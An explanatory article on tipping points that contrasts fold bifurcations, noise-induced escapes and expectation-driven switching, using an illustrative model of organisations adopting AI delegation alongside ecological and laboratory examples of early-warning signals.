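# Expectation-driven equilibrium switching compared with bifurcation, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping

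## Stable states, coordination and a model of switching

A tipping point is a point at which a small push, or a small change in conditions, sets off a large change that is hard to reverse. Ecologists and climate scientists use the idea for clear lakes that turn murky, forests that give way to grassland, and the ends of ice ages. Economists study changes that look similar, such as bank runs, currency crises and the sudden spread of a technology, but they often explain them differently. The people involved look ahead, and each acts partly on a guess about what the others will do. Comparing the two kinds of explanation requires terms from both fields and is easier with a single model that can represent both.

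### States and recovery

In dynamical-systems theory, the mathematics of change over time, the *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment. One number, x, is enough here. For a lake, x might be the density of algae. *Outside conditions*, z, affect the state, as the inflow of fertiliser does in the lake.

*Regime shifts* (Wagener, 2013), a survey of warning indicators, defines a steady state as a value of x at which the system has no tendency to change. The state is stable if the system returns to it from every nearby starting point. Unstable steady states are hardly ever observed, because some small disturbance always moves the system away from them. The starting points from which the system ends up at a given stable state form that state's *basin of attraction*. With a single state variable, an unstable steady state usually marks the boundary between two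 basins, called the *threshold*.

*Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) uses the common picture of a ball in a cup to distinguish two properties that are often conflated under the word "resilience". The first is how quickly the ball rolls back after a nudge, which depends on how steep the walls are. The second is how hard a nudge it takes to push the ball over the rim. In a narrow, steep cup, the ball rolls back quickly, but a small nudge can push it out.

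The speed of return is the *recovery rate*, κ. Close to a stable state, the gap y between the actual state and the stable one shrinks in proportion to its own size:

dy/dt = −κy, so that y(t) = y(0) · exp(−κt).

If dx/dt = f(x, z) is the law of motion, κ is minus the slope of f with respect to x at the stable state. After a time 1/κ, about 37% of the original gap between x and the stable state remains.

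Nobody can give a climate or an economy a measured shove and time its return. But small disturbances arrive constantly anyway, and κ leaves traces in how the system wobbles. Suppose steady random noise of strength σ acts on the gap, so that dy = −κy dt + σ dW, where dW stands for independent random increments. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) sets out what happens when an observer takes readings at intervals Δ. Each reading equals exp(−κΔ) times the one before, plus fresh noise. The correlation between successive readings, their *autocorrelation*, is therefore exp(−κΔ). The fresh noise has variance (σ²/2κ) · (1 − exp(−2κΔ)). In the long run the variance V of the readings has to reproduce itself from one reading to the next, so

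V = exp(−2κΔ) · V + (σ²/2κ) · (1 − exp(−2κΔ)), which gives V = σ²/(2κ).

*Critical slowing down* is the fall of κ towards zero as a stable state nears disappearance. With κ = 0.65 per year, readings a year apart have a correlation of 0.52. If κ drops to 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.90 and the variance grows by a factor of 6.5. People who look for warnings of a transition therefore watch both statistics.

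Estimates of κ from these statistics are less reliable than the formulas imply. Variance also rises if the noise gets stronger while κ stays the same (doubling σ quadruples V). Autocorrelation does not depend on σ, but it does depend on Δ. Monthly readings of the same system with κ = 0.65 have a correlation of 0.95, so autocorrelations are comparable only if the readings were taken at the same interval. Estimates of autocorrelation also depend on the length of the data window. In a simulation by Wagener in which conditions drifted slowly towards a transition, estimates from windows of 2,500 steps fell far below the true autocorrelation because each window averaged over a long stretch of the past. Windows of 250 steps gave wide error bounds, which mostly contained the true value. When several variables interact, both variance and autocorrelation can rise even though no stable state is about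 to vanish. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) derives this result for a class of systems in which the variables amplify one another's disturbances for a while before these die out.

### A coordination problem

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) includes leaving a boring lecture among its examples, along with strikes, voting and the spread of innovations. Suppose a hundred people at a lecture would all like to go but would hate to be conspicuous. Each prefers to leave if more than half of the others leave, and to stay otherwise. "Everybody stays" is then an *equilibrium* in the game theorist's sense, meaning that no one gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. "Everybody leaves" is also an equilibrium. All hundred would be happier if everybody left, but no one can bring that about alone.

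Granovetter allows for differences between people by giving each person a threshold, the share of others who must act before that person's benefits exceed the costs. If F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below r, and r(t) is the share who have acted by period t, then r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 is on the edge of a riot, with one person at threshold 0, one at threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one person, though the two crowds are almost identical. This sensitivity arises partly because the model treats people's behaviour as deterministic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the group's outcome less sensitive to exact thresholds,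 and so easier to predict.

The outcome also depends on where the group starts. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts Granovetter, who followed the process upwards from zero, with the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who solved for all the equilibria without asking how a group would reach them. An account of sudden switching needs both the set of possible equilibria and a rule for how the group moves between them.

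*Strategic complementarity* means that one actor's gain from switching grows when others switch, and if it is strong enough it can produce more than one equilibrium. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured it among US college students who use TikTok. They asked how much money a student would want for giving up the app for four weeks. The average was $55 if everyone else carried on as before, and $39 if all the other participants at the same university had also been offered money to quit. The gain from being on TikTok therefore depends on how many others use it, but this doesn't show that TikTok has two equilibria on campus. The average user still preferred to stay when the network was smaller, and the paper compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player has the same best choice whatever the others do.

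*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later brief on the same experiment, reports that the TikTok users would on average *pay* $24 to have the app switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included. Other people's use can raise the gain from joining by making those who stay out worse off. So a group can move to a new equilibrium in which many members are worse off than before, even though every member chose sensibly.

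So far everyone has reacted to what others are doing now. Game theorists call this *myopic* behaviour, and it makes equilibria hard to leave. In the two-choice coordination games that Staudigl analyses, players who respond to the present without random errors never leave a convention they have all adopted. In the lecture hall, the myopic listener gets up when she sees that half the room has gone. Another listener may expect the whole room to rise at a quarter past. She gets up then, while everyone else is still seated, because she expects others to have joined her by the time she reaches the aisle. If enough listeners share her expectation, the room does empty at a quarter past.

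Forecasts matter only if choices last, because someone who could freely reverse a decision at any instant would need to know only the present. In *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, Matsui and Matsuyama therefore model players who look ahead and maximise discounted future payoffs, but who are committed to each choice for a while.

### The shared model

Imagine many organisations, each with a task that it can keep with people or delegate to an AI system. The state x is the share that delegates. An organisation's yearly advantage from delegating is

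z + βx − c.

Here z represents outside conditions such as the capability and price of AI systems, β measures complementarity, and c is the organisation's cost of delegating, which varies between organisations. A positive β is an assumption at this stage. It could arise because suppliers build their software for delegated work, or because competitors' lower prices hurt organisations that do not delegate.

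Organisations do not reconsider all the time. Each gets a chance to revise at random moments, on average δ times a year. In a short interval dt a fraction δ·dt of them come up for review. Among those, the ones with c below z + βx choose to delegate. Write F(a) for the share of organisations with a cost below a. The share then moves according to

dx/dt = δ · [F(z + βx) − x].

This is Granovetter's rule in continuous time. For F a smooth curve is convenient, and Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, provide the precedent with their logistic model of choice, in which several equilibria exist once the social influence exceeds a threshold. With an average cost of 1 the logistic curve is

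F(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − 1)/s)),

where s sets how much costs differ. The value s = 0.16 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.29.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| x | share of organisations that delegate | follows from the model |
| z | outside conditions | varies; 0.5 in the first example |
| β | complementarity | 1 |
| c | own cost of delegating | average 1 |
| s | spread of own costs | 0.16 |
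| δ | revision rate | 1 per year |
| θ | discount rate | varies |
| ρ | speed at which z changes | varies |
| σ | strength of random disturbances | varies |

All numbers from this model are illustrative. They do not rest on estimates of β or s from real organisations, and the base values mainly keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

At z = 0.5 the model has three steady states. Two are stable, with 6% and 94% of organisations delegating, and the unstable one at 50% is the threshold. Starting from 40%, the share sinks to 6%; starting from 60%, it climbs to 94%. The recovery rate at a stable state is

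κ = δ · [1 − βx(1 − x)/s],

which comes to about 0.65 per year at x = 0.06. Without complementarity it would be δ itself, 1 per year, because a disturbance would fade just as fast as organisations came up for review. With β = 1, each extra percentage point of delegation tempts about a third of a point more at the next reviews, and this slows the return. At the threshold the same formula gives −0.56, so gaps grow there. For the logistic curve, three steady states are possible only if β exceeds 4s, or 0.64 at the base spread, and then only for a middle range of z. In the simpler case where every organisation has exactly the same cost of 1, the stable states lie at 0 and 100%, the threshold at x = 1 − z (for z between 0 and 1), and the recovery rate at either end is δ.

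Forward-looking organisations need one change. A choice made today is still in force after a time u with probability exp(−δu), and payoffs at that distance count for exp(−θu) as much as present ones. The organisation should therefore compare its cost c with a weighted average of future benefits:

A(t) = (δ + θ) ∫ exp(−(δ + θ)(u − t)) · [z(u) + βx(u)] du, with u running from t to infinity.

*Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics* (Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer, 2003) uses the same payoff, in different notation, for players who must commit for a random time. The share now follows dx/dt = δ · [F(A(t)) − x]. At the base revision rate, the average look-ahead, 1/(δ + θ), is a little under a year. If x and z are constant, A equals z + βx, so foresight does not move the steady states, but it does change the possible paths between them.

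The model leaves out a good deal. Every organisation responds to the overall share x, whereas real ones mostly watch their own suppliers and rivals, and on a network the outcome depends on the pattern of links as well as the average. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) studies that case and finds that, under myopic play, a low starting share leads to equilibria with little coordination, as it does here. The model also assumes that no organisation is large enough to move x alone, that delegation is all or nothing, and that switching back costs no more than switching forward. The share x also does not affect z, although more delegation would presumably bring AI developers more revenue and therefore better systems. Several of these omissions probably make switching easier to reverse in the model than in reality.

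### Three kinds of tipping and a missing one

The standard classification of abrupt transitions comes from climate science. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2012) consider a system of the form dx/dt = f(x, z(t)), where z represents external conditions that vary over time. They classify its transitions by cause. In *bifurcation tipping*, slowly changing conditions remove or destabilise the system's present stable state. In *noise-induced tipping*, random disturbances push the system out of a state that remains stable. In *rate-induced tipping*, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its moving stable state, even if that state never vanishes.

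Bifurcation and noise-induced tipping were already familiar, so the paper focused on rate-induced tipping. It showed that each mechanism can cause a transition alone, found all three in one simple model of the Earth's energy balance, and allowed for combinations of them. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) add transitions after a single large shock, transitions that depend on when in a cycle a disturbance hits, and slow drifts past a state that no longer exists. They also expect any real case to have features of more than one type.

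All of these categories take the law of motion f as given, so the present state, the path of outside conditions and the noise together determine the future. This holds for myopic organisations but not for forward-looking ones, because A(t) contains the values of x after time t. Those values depend on what the organisations decide now, and more than one future may be consistent with the same starting point. Oyama and colleagues note in a footnote that, because several paths are possible, perfect-foresight dynamics "cannot be considered as a dynamical system". The three definitions therefore do not obviously cover a case in which a group leaves a stable state because its members expect one another to leave, with z constant and no disturbance to anyone's payoff.

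## Bifurcation tipping and why recovery slows before it

Suppose AI systems slowly become cheaper and more capable, so that z rises, and organisations respond only to the present. At z = 0.5, about 6% of organisations delegate. The share rises with z, slowly at first, and reaches 20% when z is about 0.578. Beyond that value the low state no longer exists, and the share keeps climbing until it settles near 97%. This change requires no shock or shared belief about the future. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of a system's steady states. This one is a *fold*, in which a stable and an unstable state merge and vanish.

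### The fold in the shared model

At a steady state the share reproduces itself, so F(z + βx) = x. Solving this for z with the logistic curve gives

z = 1 − βx + s · ln(x/(1 − x)).

Now push the share a small distance y away from a steady state. The benefit of delegating changes by βy, and the share of organisations that want to delegate changes by about βF′y, where F′ is the slope of F at the steady state. The slope is large when many organisations have costs so close to the benefit that a small change decides the matter for them. Putting this into the law of motion gives

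dy/dt = δ(βF′y − y) = −κy, with κ = δ(1 − βF′).

The product βF′ is the number of further organisations that one additional delegating organisation draws in at the next reviews. At a share of 6%, it is about a third. As z rises, the benefit moves towards the middle of the cost distribution, where more organisations are concentrated, so βF′ grows. Once βF′ reaches 1, each newcomer brings in one more, and the share no longer returns to its earlier level after a small disturbance.

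For the logistic curve, F′ = x(1 − x)/s. With the base values, βF′ = 1 requires x(1 − x) = 0.16, which gives x = 0.2 and z ≈ 0.578. (The other solution, x = 0.8 at z ≈ 0.422, is where the high state vanishes if z falls.) Recovery fails exactly where the state disappears because, along the line of steady states, z changes with x at the rate s/(x(1 − x)) − β, which is zero precisely when βF′ = 1. So 0.578 is the highest z at which a low steady state exists.

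The values below are illustrations calculated from the shared model with δ = 1 per year.

| Share that delegates | z | Threshold | κ per year | Recovery time 1/κ | Yearly autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4789 | 56% | 0.70 | 1.4 years | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.5484 | 36% | 0.44 | 2.3 years | 0.65 |
| 15% | 0.5725 | 26% | 0.20 | 4.9 years | 0.82 |
| 19% | 0.5780 | 21% | 0.04 | 26 years | 0.96 |
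| 20% | 0.5782 | 20% | 0 | no recovery | 1 |

Wagener shows that close to a fold, the distance from the stable state to the threshold and the speed of recovery shrink in proportion. We can therefore infer a good deal from the recovery speed about how hard a push would send the system past the threshold, which is the main reason for taking κ seriously as a warning. Far from a fold, we can infer little about this from the recovery speed.

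According to Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, every continuous model that approaches a fold slows down in this way, whether or not it uses the logistic curve. They illustrate this with a simulated population under harvest. At a maximum harvest rate of 1, far from collapse, successive readings had a correlation of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.016. At a rate of 2.6, closer to collapse, the correlation was 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.091. Folds also occur outside ecology. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) describes market crashes and swings of opinion using a model from the physics of magnets, in which agents who differ from one another also imitate one another.

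Crossing the fold is hard to undo. Once the share has settled at the high state, bringing z back to 0.57 barely changes the share, because the high state persists until z falls to 0.422.

The crossing itself can be slow, though. At z = 0.588, just past the fold, a share that starts at 6% takes about 18 years to reach 50%. It spends 12 of those years between 12% and 28%, near where the low state used to be. Going from 50% to 90% takes only 3 more years. Wagener describes the same delay in systems under slow forcing, which stay near the old steady state for a while after both it and its basin have disappeared. The change is still easy to reverse during such a delay. If z dropped to 0.5 while the share was below 50%, the share would fall back to 6%.

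### How late the slowing comes

Scheffer and colleagues write that slowing typically starts far from the bifurcation. Whether this holds in the shared model depends on how one measures distance. When 10% delegate, which is halfway to the fold in terms of the share, κ has already fallen by more than half from its maximum. But if z rises from 0 at a constant speed, yearly autocorrelation increases only from 0.37 to 0.40 over the first half of the distance to the fold, a change too small to detect. It reaches 0.50 after 83% of the distance, 0.65 after 95% and 0.82 after 99%.

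The late rise follows from a square root. Write d for the remaining distance 0.578 − z, and u for the share measured from its value at the fold, x − 0.2. Close to the fold, with β = 1, the law of motion is approximately

du/dt = δ · [½F″u² − d],

where F″ = (1 − 2x)/s = 3.75 measures how sharply F bends there. The stable state lies at u = −√(2d/F″), and the slope at that point gives

κ ≈ δ · √(2F″d) ≈ 2.7 · δ · √d.

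At z = 0.5725 this formula gives 0.21, while the exact value is 0.20. κ halves when z covers three quarters of the remaining distance, so half of the decline happens in the last quarter. The same law applies to folds in general. In Wagener's step-by-step version, where a parameter μ approaches its critical value μc, the autocorrelation is 1 − 2√(μc − μ).

The autocorrelations in the table assume that the share has time to settle around its steady state at each z, but conditions keep changing while the system recovers. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, state that the noise must be much faster than the system's recovery, and the recovery much faster than the approach to the fold. If z rises by 0.01 a year, the recovery time exceeds the time left before the fold from z ≈ 0.554 onwards. By then κ has fallen only to about 0.40 and yearly autocorrelation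 has risen only to about 0.67. If z rises a tenth as fast, autocorrelation can reach about 0.82 before the recovery time exceeds the time left. An observer may therefore never measure the high values in the last rows of the table, even though they are real properties of the model.

Having to estimate the autocorrelation from data makes matters worse. In Wagener's simulations μ rose by 0.0001 per step, with noise of strength 0.01. If a window of 2,500 steps ends at the fold, the true autocorrelation within it rises from 0 to 1, and its simple average is one third. A window of 250 steps covers only the range from 0.68 to 1, but has a tenth of the data. With yearly figures on delegation, the trade-off would be worse. The standard error of an autocorrelation a estimated from n readings is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), or about 0.17 for a = 0.65 and twenty readings. That is more than the increase from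 0.50 to 0.65, and at 0.01 a year z would have moved by 0.2 over those twenty years.

### A fold in a laboratory population

A yeast experiment gives direct evidence of slowing, which none of these difficulties casts doubt on. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) located a fold experimentally, then measured fluctuations as the system approached it. They noted that earlier laboratory studies of warning signals had not determined their tipping points directly.

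Budding yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell can live partly on the sugars that its neighbours release. Cells therefore grow about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at very low ones. This is a form of complementarity, and it gives the population two possible outcomes. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh medium, for example 1 part in 750. The *dilution factor* plays the role of z, and raising it acts like raising the death rate.

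The researchers started cultures at many different densities at each of eight dilution factors, and mapped both the stable density and the threshold below which a population died out. At a factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, survival depended on the starting density. As the factor rose, the stable density and the threshold moved closer together, and above the fold all populations collapsed. Populations at low dilution factors recovered from a one-day salt shock, while those at higher factors went extinct, which confirmed that the basin of attraction had shrunk.

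To measure slowing, they let populations settle at a fixed dilution factor and then tracked at least 46 replicates for five days. The standard deviation of population density began to increase substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000 and eventually more than doubled. Above a factor of 1,200, the autocorrelation time, which corresponds to 1/κ, rose from less than two days to more than a week. The two increases are consistent, since V = σ²/(2κ) implies that if 1/κ grows three and a half times under constant noise, the standard deviation should grow about 1.9 times.

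Asymmetry in the fluctuations was a less successful indicator. Scheffer and colleagues had expected it to increase near a fold, because the threshold approaches from only one side and the system moves slowly near it. Dai and colleagues found no systematic change in asymmetry, but their simulations suggested that their sample was too small to reveal one.

The experiment shows that recovery slows before a real fold, but not that an observer would notice in time. Each population lived under constant conditions, and dozens of replicates replaced a long record, so there was no need to choose a time window to analyze. A single society has only one record, and its conditions keep changing while people collect it.

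Even in the laboratory, the position of the fold remained uncertain. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, a study of the same kind of yeast system, fitted a growth model to measurements and put the tipping point at a dilution factor of about 1,505, while *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* used 1,600. According to the first study, the region near the tipping point is hard to map because noise obscures the signal and researchers have to watch a population for longer to tell whether it is stable.

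### Folds without a visible signal

The derivation of κ assumed a smooth F. If every organisation has the same cost of 1, F is a step and recovery never slows. Yearly autocorrelation stays at 0.37 until the state in which nobody delegates disappears at z = 1, even though the threshold approaches that state throughout. Real organisations have different costs, but the less they differ, the later recovery slows, so a fairly uniform industry would give less warning than a varied one. At the base spread of s = 0.16, κ drops to half of δ when z has covered 93% of the distance from 0 to the fold, compared with about 99% at s = 0.05.

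Treating F as smooth also assumes a large population. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) compares finite groups in a threshold model of social tipping with the formula that holds in the limit of infinitely many agents. Close to the fold, even groups of ten million agents deviated substantially from the formula.

Noise has to be small as well. With σ = 0.05 in the shared model, the typical fluctuation at a share of 10% is about 5 percentage points, and the threshold is 26 points away. At a share of 15%, the typical fluctuation is about 8 points and the threshold is only 11 points away, so noise may well push the share across the threshold before the system reaches the fold.

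Detecting the slowdown also depends on what the observer measures. A real economy has many variables, but only one combination of them, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call the critical direction, slows down at a fold. They model an observer whose data mix this slow variable with another that fluctuates steadily and carries no information about the fold. The measured variance is the sum of the two variables' contributions, and the measured autocorrelation is the average of their autocorrelations, weighted by those contributions. Both measures still rise eventually, because the slow variable's variance grows without limit, but if the irrelevant fluctuations are large, the rise becomes visible only very close to the fold. An observer who mistakes the mixture for the slow variable will also think the fold is further away than it is.

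In the shared model, suppose that analysts cannot observe the delegated share and use total spending on AI instead. Spending moves with the share but also has independent swings, which have a yearly autocorrelation of 0.5 and ten times the variance that the share has when 5% delegate. As delegation goes from 5% to 10%, 15% and 19%, the share's autocorrelation rises from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.82 and 0.96, while that of spending rises from 0.50 to 0.52, 0.58 and 0.80. At 15%, with 99% of the distance to the fold covered, the spending data would look almost unchanged. This example supports Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's conclusion that a missing signal does not show that a system is far from a transition.

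In their analysis, variance rises more steeply before the fold when the noise is correlated over time than when it is uncorrelated. But successive readings are also more strongly correlated throughout, so an equally precise estimate needs a longer window.

The theory also assumes that the system is near a steady state. Wagener gives a counterexample in which the system fluctuates chaotically without any outside noise. Changing one parameter from 4 to 4.00001 allows the system to escape to a distant state. The autocorrelation is close to zero at both values and does not rise before the escape.

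### False alarms and reversed signals

Slowing can also occur when no abrupt change is coming. If the spread of costs in the shared model is raised to s = 0.26, β is less than 4s, so the model always has only one steady state and no fold. As the share passes 50%, κ still drops to 0.04 and yearly autocorrelation peaks at 0.96, the same values as in the base case just before the low state vanishes. The share moves from 40% to 60% while z changes by only about 0.01. This change is fast but continuous, and it reverses if z reverses. Scheffer and colleagues accept that their indicators also respond to such harmless thresholds, though perhaps less strongly.

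Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, explain why autocorrelation and variance cannot distinguish abrupt transitions from gradual ones. These statistics reflect the response to small disturbances, whereas abruptness depends on the response to larger ones. In simulations of a different bifurcation, where a state can lose stability either gradually or abruptly, they also estimated this nonlinear response. Their method told the two apart more reliably with longer records, stronger noise and data from closer to the transition, but these conditions also made noise more likely to trigger the abrupt jump first.

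It is hard to say how often such false alarms occur in practice, partly because of how researchers choose their cases. In *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, Hagstrom and Levin (2021) judge that the indicators have not yet lived up to their early promise in real systems, partly because researchers often calibrate them on systems already known to tip. Such a sample can show how often a warning preceded a transition, but it is more useful to know how often a warning leads to a transition, which also requires data on systems that slowed down and did not tip.

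Before some transitions, recovery speeds up instead of slowing. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a basin that narrows while the barrier around it keeps its height, like a cup whose walls move closer together and get steeper. Compressing the basin by a factor of k raises the recovery rate by a factor of k², so variance and autocorrelation fall. The time until noise drives the system out of the basin also falls by a factor of k².

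In one set of simulations, a species that needs a minimum population to survive was losing territory to a competitor. Variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half, which an observer looking for slowing would have taken for growing stability. Yet all 5,000 simulated populations collapsed within 871 time units. This doesn't contradict the fold derivation, because noise caused the collapses and no state vanished, but it shows that a rising κ doesn't prove a system is safe.

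Titus and colleagues point out that changes that speed up recovery can also cancel out those that slow it down. In the shared model, a change in the revision rate would be enough to do this. Suppose z rises from 0.548 to 0.5725 while organisations go from reviewing their choices once a year to 2.15 times a year. The distance between the share and the threshold shrinks from 26 percentage points to 11, but κ is 0.44 at both the start and the end.

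## Noise-induced tipping

At z = 0.5, the low state in the shared model is not close to vanishing. But if random disturbances pushed the share of delegating organisations from 6% past the 50% threshold, the share would keep rising to 94% on its own, with z unchanged. The time before such a crossing occurs depends mainly on how strong the disturbances are.

### Escape over a barrier

A system with a single state variable can be described by dx/dt = −U′(x), where U(x) is the height of a landscape at x. Stable states lie at the bottoms of valleys and thresholds at the tops of ridges. The barrier ΔU is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. Random disturbances of strength σ make the system jitter around the valley floor. Most disturbances fade within a time of about 1/κ, so the system crosses the ridge only if enough of them push it toward the ridge in quick succession.

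Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the formula for the mean time this takes. In one dimension it is

T ≈ 2π/√(κ · κ_b) · exp(2ΔU/σ²),

where κ is the recovery rate at the stable state and κ_b is the rate at which gaps grow at the threshold. The barrier and the noise are in the exponent, so small changes in either have large effects.

The system dx/dt = x − x³ has stable states at −1 and 1 and a threshold at 0. Its landscape is U = x⁴/4 − x²/2, so the barrier is 1/4. The slope of x − x³ is −2 at the stable states and 1 at the threshold, which gives κ = 2, κ_b = 1 and T ≈ 4.44 · exp(0.5/σ²).

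| Noise σ | Typical fluctuation σ/√(2κ) | Mean wait T | Recovery rate κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1,150 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 13,000 | 2 |

By the formula, halving the noise σ from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the mean wait about 400 times longer but leaves the recovery rate unchanged. The formula holds for weak noise. At σ = 0.5 the exact mean wait is about 41, while at σ = 0.3 the formula is less than 10% too low. The recovery rate measures the valley's curvature at its floor, which is not enough to determine how high the ridge is or how soon the system will cross it.

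Berglund's outline of the proof also explains why the timing is unpredictable. We can divide time into stretches long enough that the system's starting point no longer matters. Each stretch then has the same small chance of a crossing, independent of the earlier stretches. The waiting time therefore becomes exponentially distributed as the noise gets weaker. This makes it *memoryless*, meaning that the expected time left until a crossing does not depend on how much time has already passed. At σ = 0.3, the chance of a crossing in the next 100 time units is about 8%, whether the system has been in its state for 10 units or for 5,000. Half of all waits are shorter than 800 units, and about one in seven is more than twice the mean.

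The crossing itself is quick. When noise is weak, the system most likely climbs the ridge by retracing the path of an ordinary recovery in reverse. In the example, the climb from 0.9 to 0.1 along this path takes about 3 time units. A record of such a system would show about a thousand time units of ordinary fluctuation and then a sudden departure, and the way the system recovers from small disturbances need not change beforehand.

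### Warnings in records chosen because they tipped

Yet researchers sometimes find rising variance and autocorrelation before shifts caused by noise alone. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, reproduced this by simulating a population that grows at high density but dies out below a threshold. They kept all parameters constant, so conditions did not deteriorate, and started each run of 50,000 time units at the healthy level. The population collapsed by chance in 266 runs.

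For each of these, they took the 500 readings before the collapse, stopping while the population was still above the threshold, and calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window. They measured the trend in each indicator with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is positive when a series tends to rise. Many of the collapsed populations had much larger values of τ than the runs as a whole, although the same random process with the same parameters generated them all.

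This result comes from how the researchers chose the runs. Far from its stable state, a population is more likely to move back than further out, so populations that reach the threshold usually get there through a rapid series of steps in one direction. These steps resemble one another, which raises the autocorrelation, and take the population far from its average, which raises the variance. If this excursion fills enough of the last window, both indicators rise. Cutting the record off before the excursion would remove the effect, but in real data nobody knows where the excursion begins, and an earlier cut would also weaken a genuine signal of an approaching fold.

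A well-known example of the fallacy in the paper's title is a criminal case in which the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction in 1968. An expert witness had calculated that a random person would match the culprit's description with a probability below 1 in 12 million, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. The probability that an innocent person matches is different from the probability that a matching person is innocent. Likewise, an indicator may rise before many transitions even if its rises are rarely followed by one.

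Suppose one system in a hundred is about to tip, and an indicator rises in half of those systems and in a tenth of all others. Then only about 5% of alarms are correct. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tests whether such signals separate honey bee colonies that later collapse from colonies that survive, and concludes that they do not provide actionable early warnings.

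The ecologist John Drake argued that the bias is itself useful, because if populations about to collapse by chance show rising indicators, an observer could watch for them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) responded in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with a system that has only one stable state and so can't tip. They simulated it many times and selected the runs that made an unusually large excursion. Indicators also trended upward in these runs, so the pattern accompanies any large excursion, whether or not there is a threshold.

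A system halfway up the ridge is more likely to cross than one on the valley floor, so seeing it there tells an observer something, but a crossing is still unlikely. In the example with σ = 0.3, a system that has drifted from 1 to 0.5 returns to 1 before reaching 0 about 96% of the time. Any warning would also come only a few time units before the crossing, and only to an observer who took readings often enough to see the excursion.

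The selection effect does not invalidate every warning. When Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of an approaching fold to the 266 collapsed populations, none of the fits showed a significant drift towards a fold. A method that looks for the pattern of a fold was therefore less prone to false alarms than a general search for rising indicators, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it is immune. Replicated experiments, such as the yeast experiment, avoid the problem altogether because they keep the cases that did not tip.

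### A barrier that is really shrinking

Sometimes deteriorating conditions slow a system's recovery, and noise tips the system before its stable state disappears. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, treat the loss of recovery and the risk of escape as separate quantities and show that they change at different speeds near a fold. The recovery rate falls as d^(1/2) and the barrier to escape as d^(3/2), where d is the remaining distance to the fold.

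The approximation near the fold in the shared model shows where the second exponent comes from. There the share's velocity is ½F″u² − d (for δ = 1), and the stable state and the threshold lie at u = −w and u = w, with w = √(2d/F″). The barrier is the area between this curve and zero:

ΔU = ∫ (d − ½F″u²) du from −w to w = (4/3) · d · w.

Since w grows as √d, ΔU grows as d^(3/2). When d has fallen to a quarter of its initial value, κ has halved, but the barrier ΔU has fallen to an eighth. The waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier, so it drops much faster than κ or ΔU.

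In the full shared model with σ = 0.05, for example, the mean wait in the low state is about 500 million years at z = 0.5. At z = 0.548, where 10% of organisations delegate, it is about 800 years, although κ has fallen only from 0.65 to 0.44 per year. At z = 0.5725 the barrier is too low for Kramers' formula to apply, and the share is likely to cross within a few decades. Around z = 0.548, therefore, the slowing does warn of growing risk, but the date of the crossing still depends on chance.

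Wagener simulated such a mixed case by letting the parameter drift towards the fold at the same speed as in his earlier runs, but with noise ten times stronger (σ = 0.1). The estimated autocorrelation rose before the shift. Fitting the square-root law for a fold to these estimates and extrapolating gave a shift at about step 2,500, but the system left its state at about step 2,150. If the fold really lay at step 2,500, the stable state was still about 0.37 from the threshold when the system left it, roughly three times the system's typical fluctuation. The rising autocorrelation therefore correctly indicated that the state was becoming less resilient, but the extrapolated date was about 350 steps too late.

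Wagener then applies the same methods to the abrupt warming that ended the last ice age, using temperatures from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. With windows of 455 readings, the estimated autocorrelation rises towards the transition, and a rank test confirms the trend. But successive windows share most of their data, so the estimates are far from independent. Once Wagener adds error bounds, the rise looks much smaller, and with windows of 250 readings the estimates oscillate instead. The autocorrelation is close to 1 throughout. He concludes that the climate was in a state of low resilience and that noise probably pushed it out of that state.

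This reading is reasonable but tentative, because it rests on a single record and a comparison with simulated ones. Wagener had to filter out slow changes first, since nobody knows where the steady state lay. His own noisy simulation also shows that autocorrelation can rise before a noise-induced shift, so whether it rises does not establish the cause.

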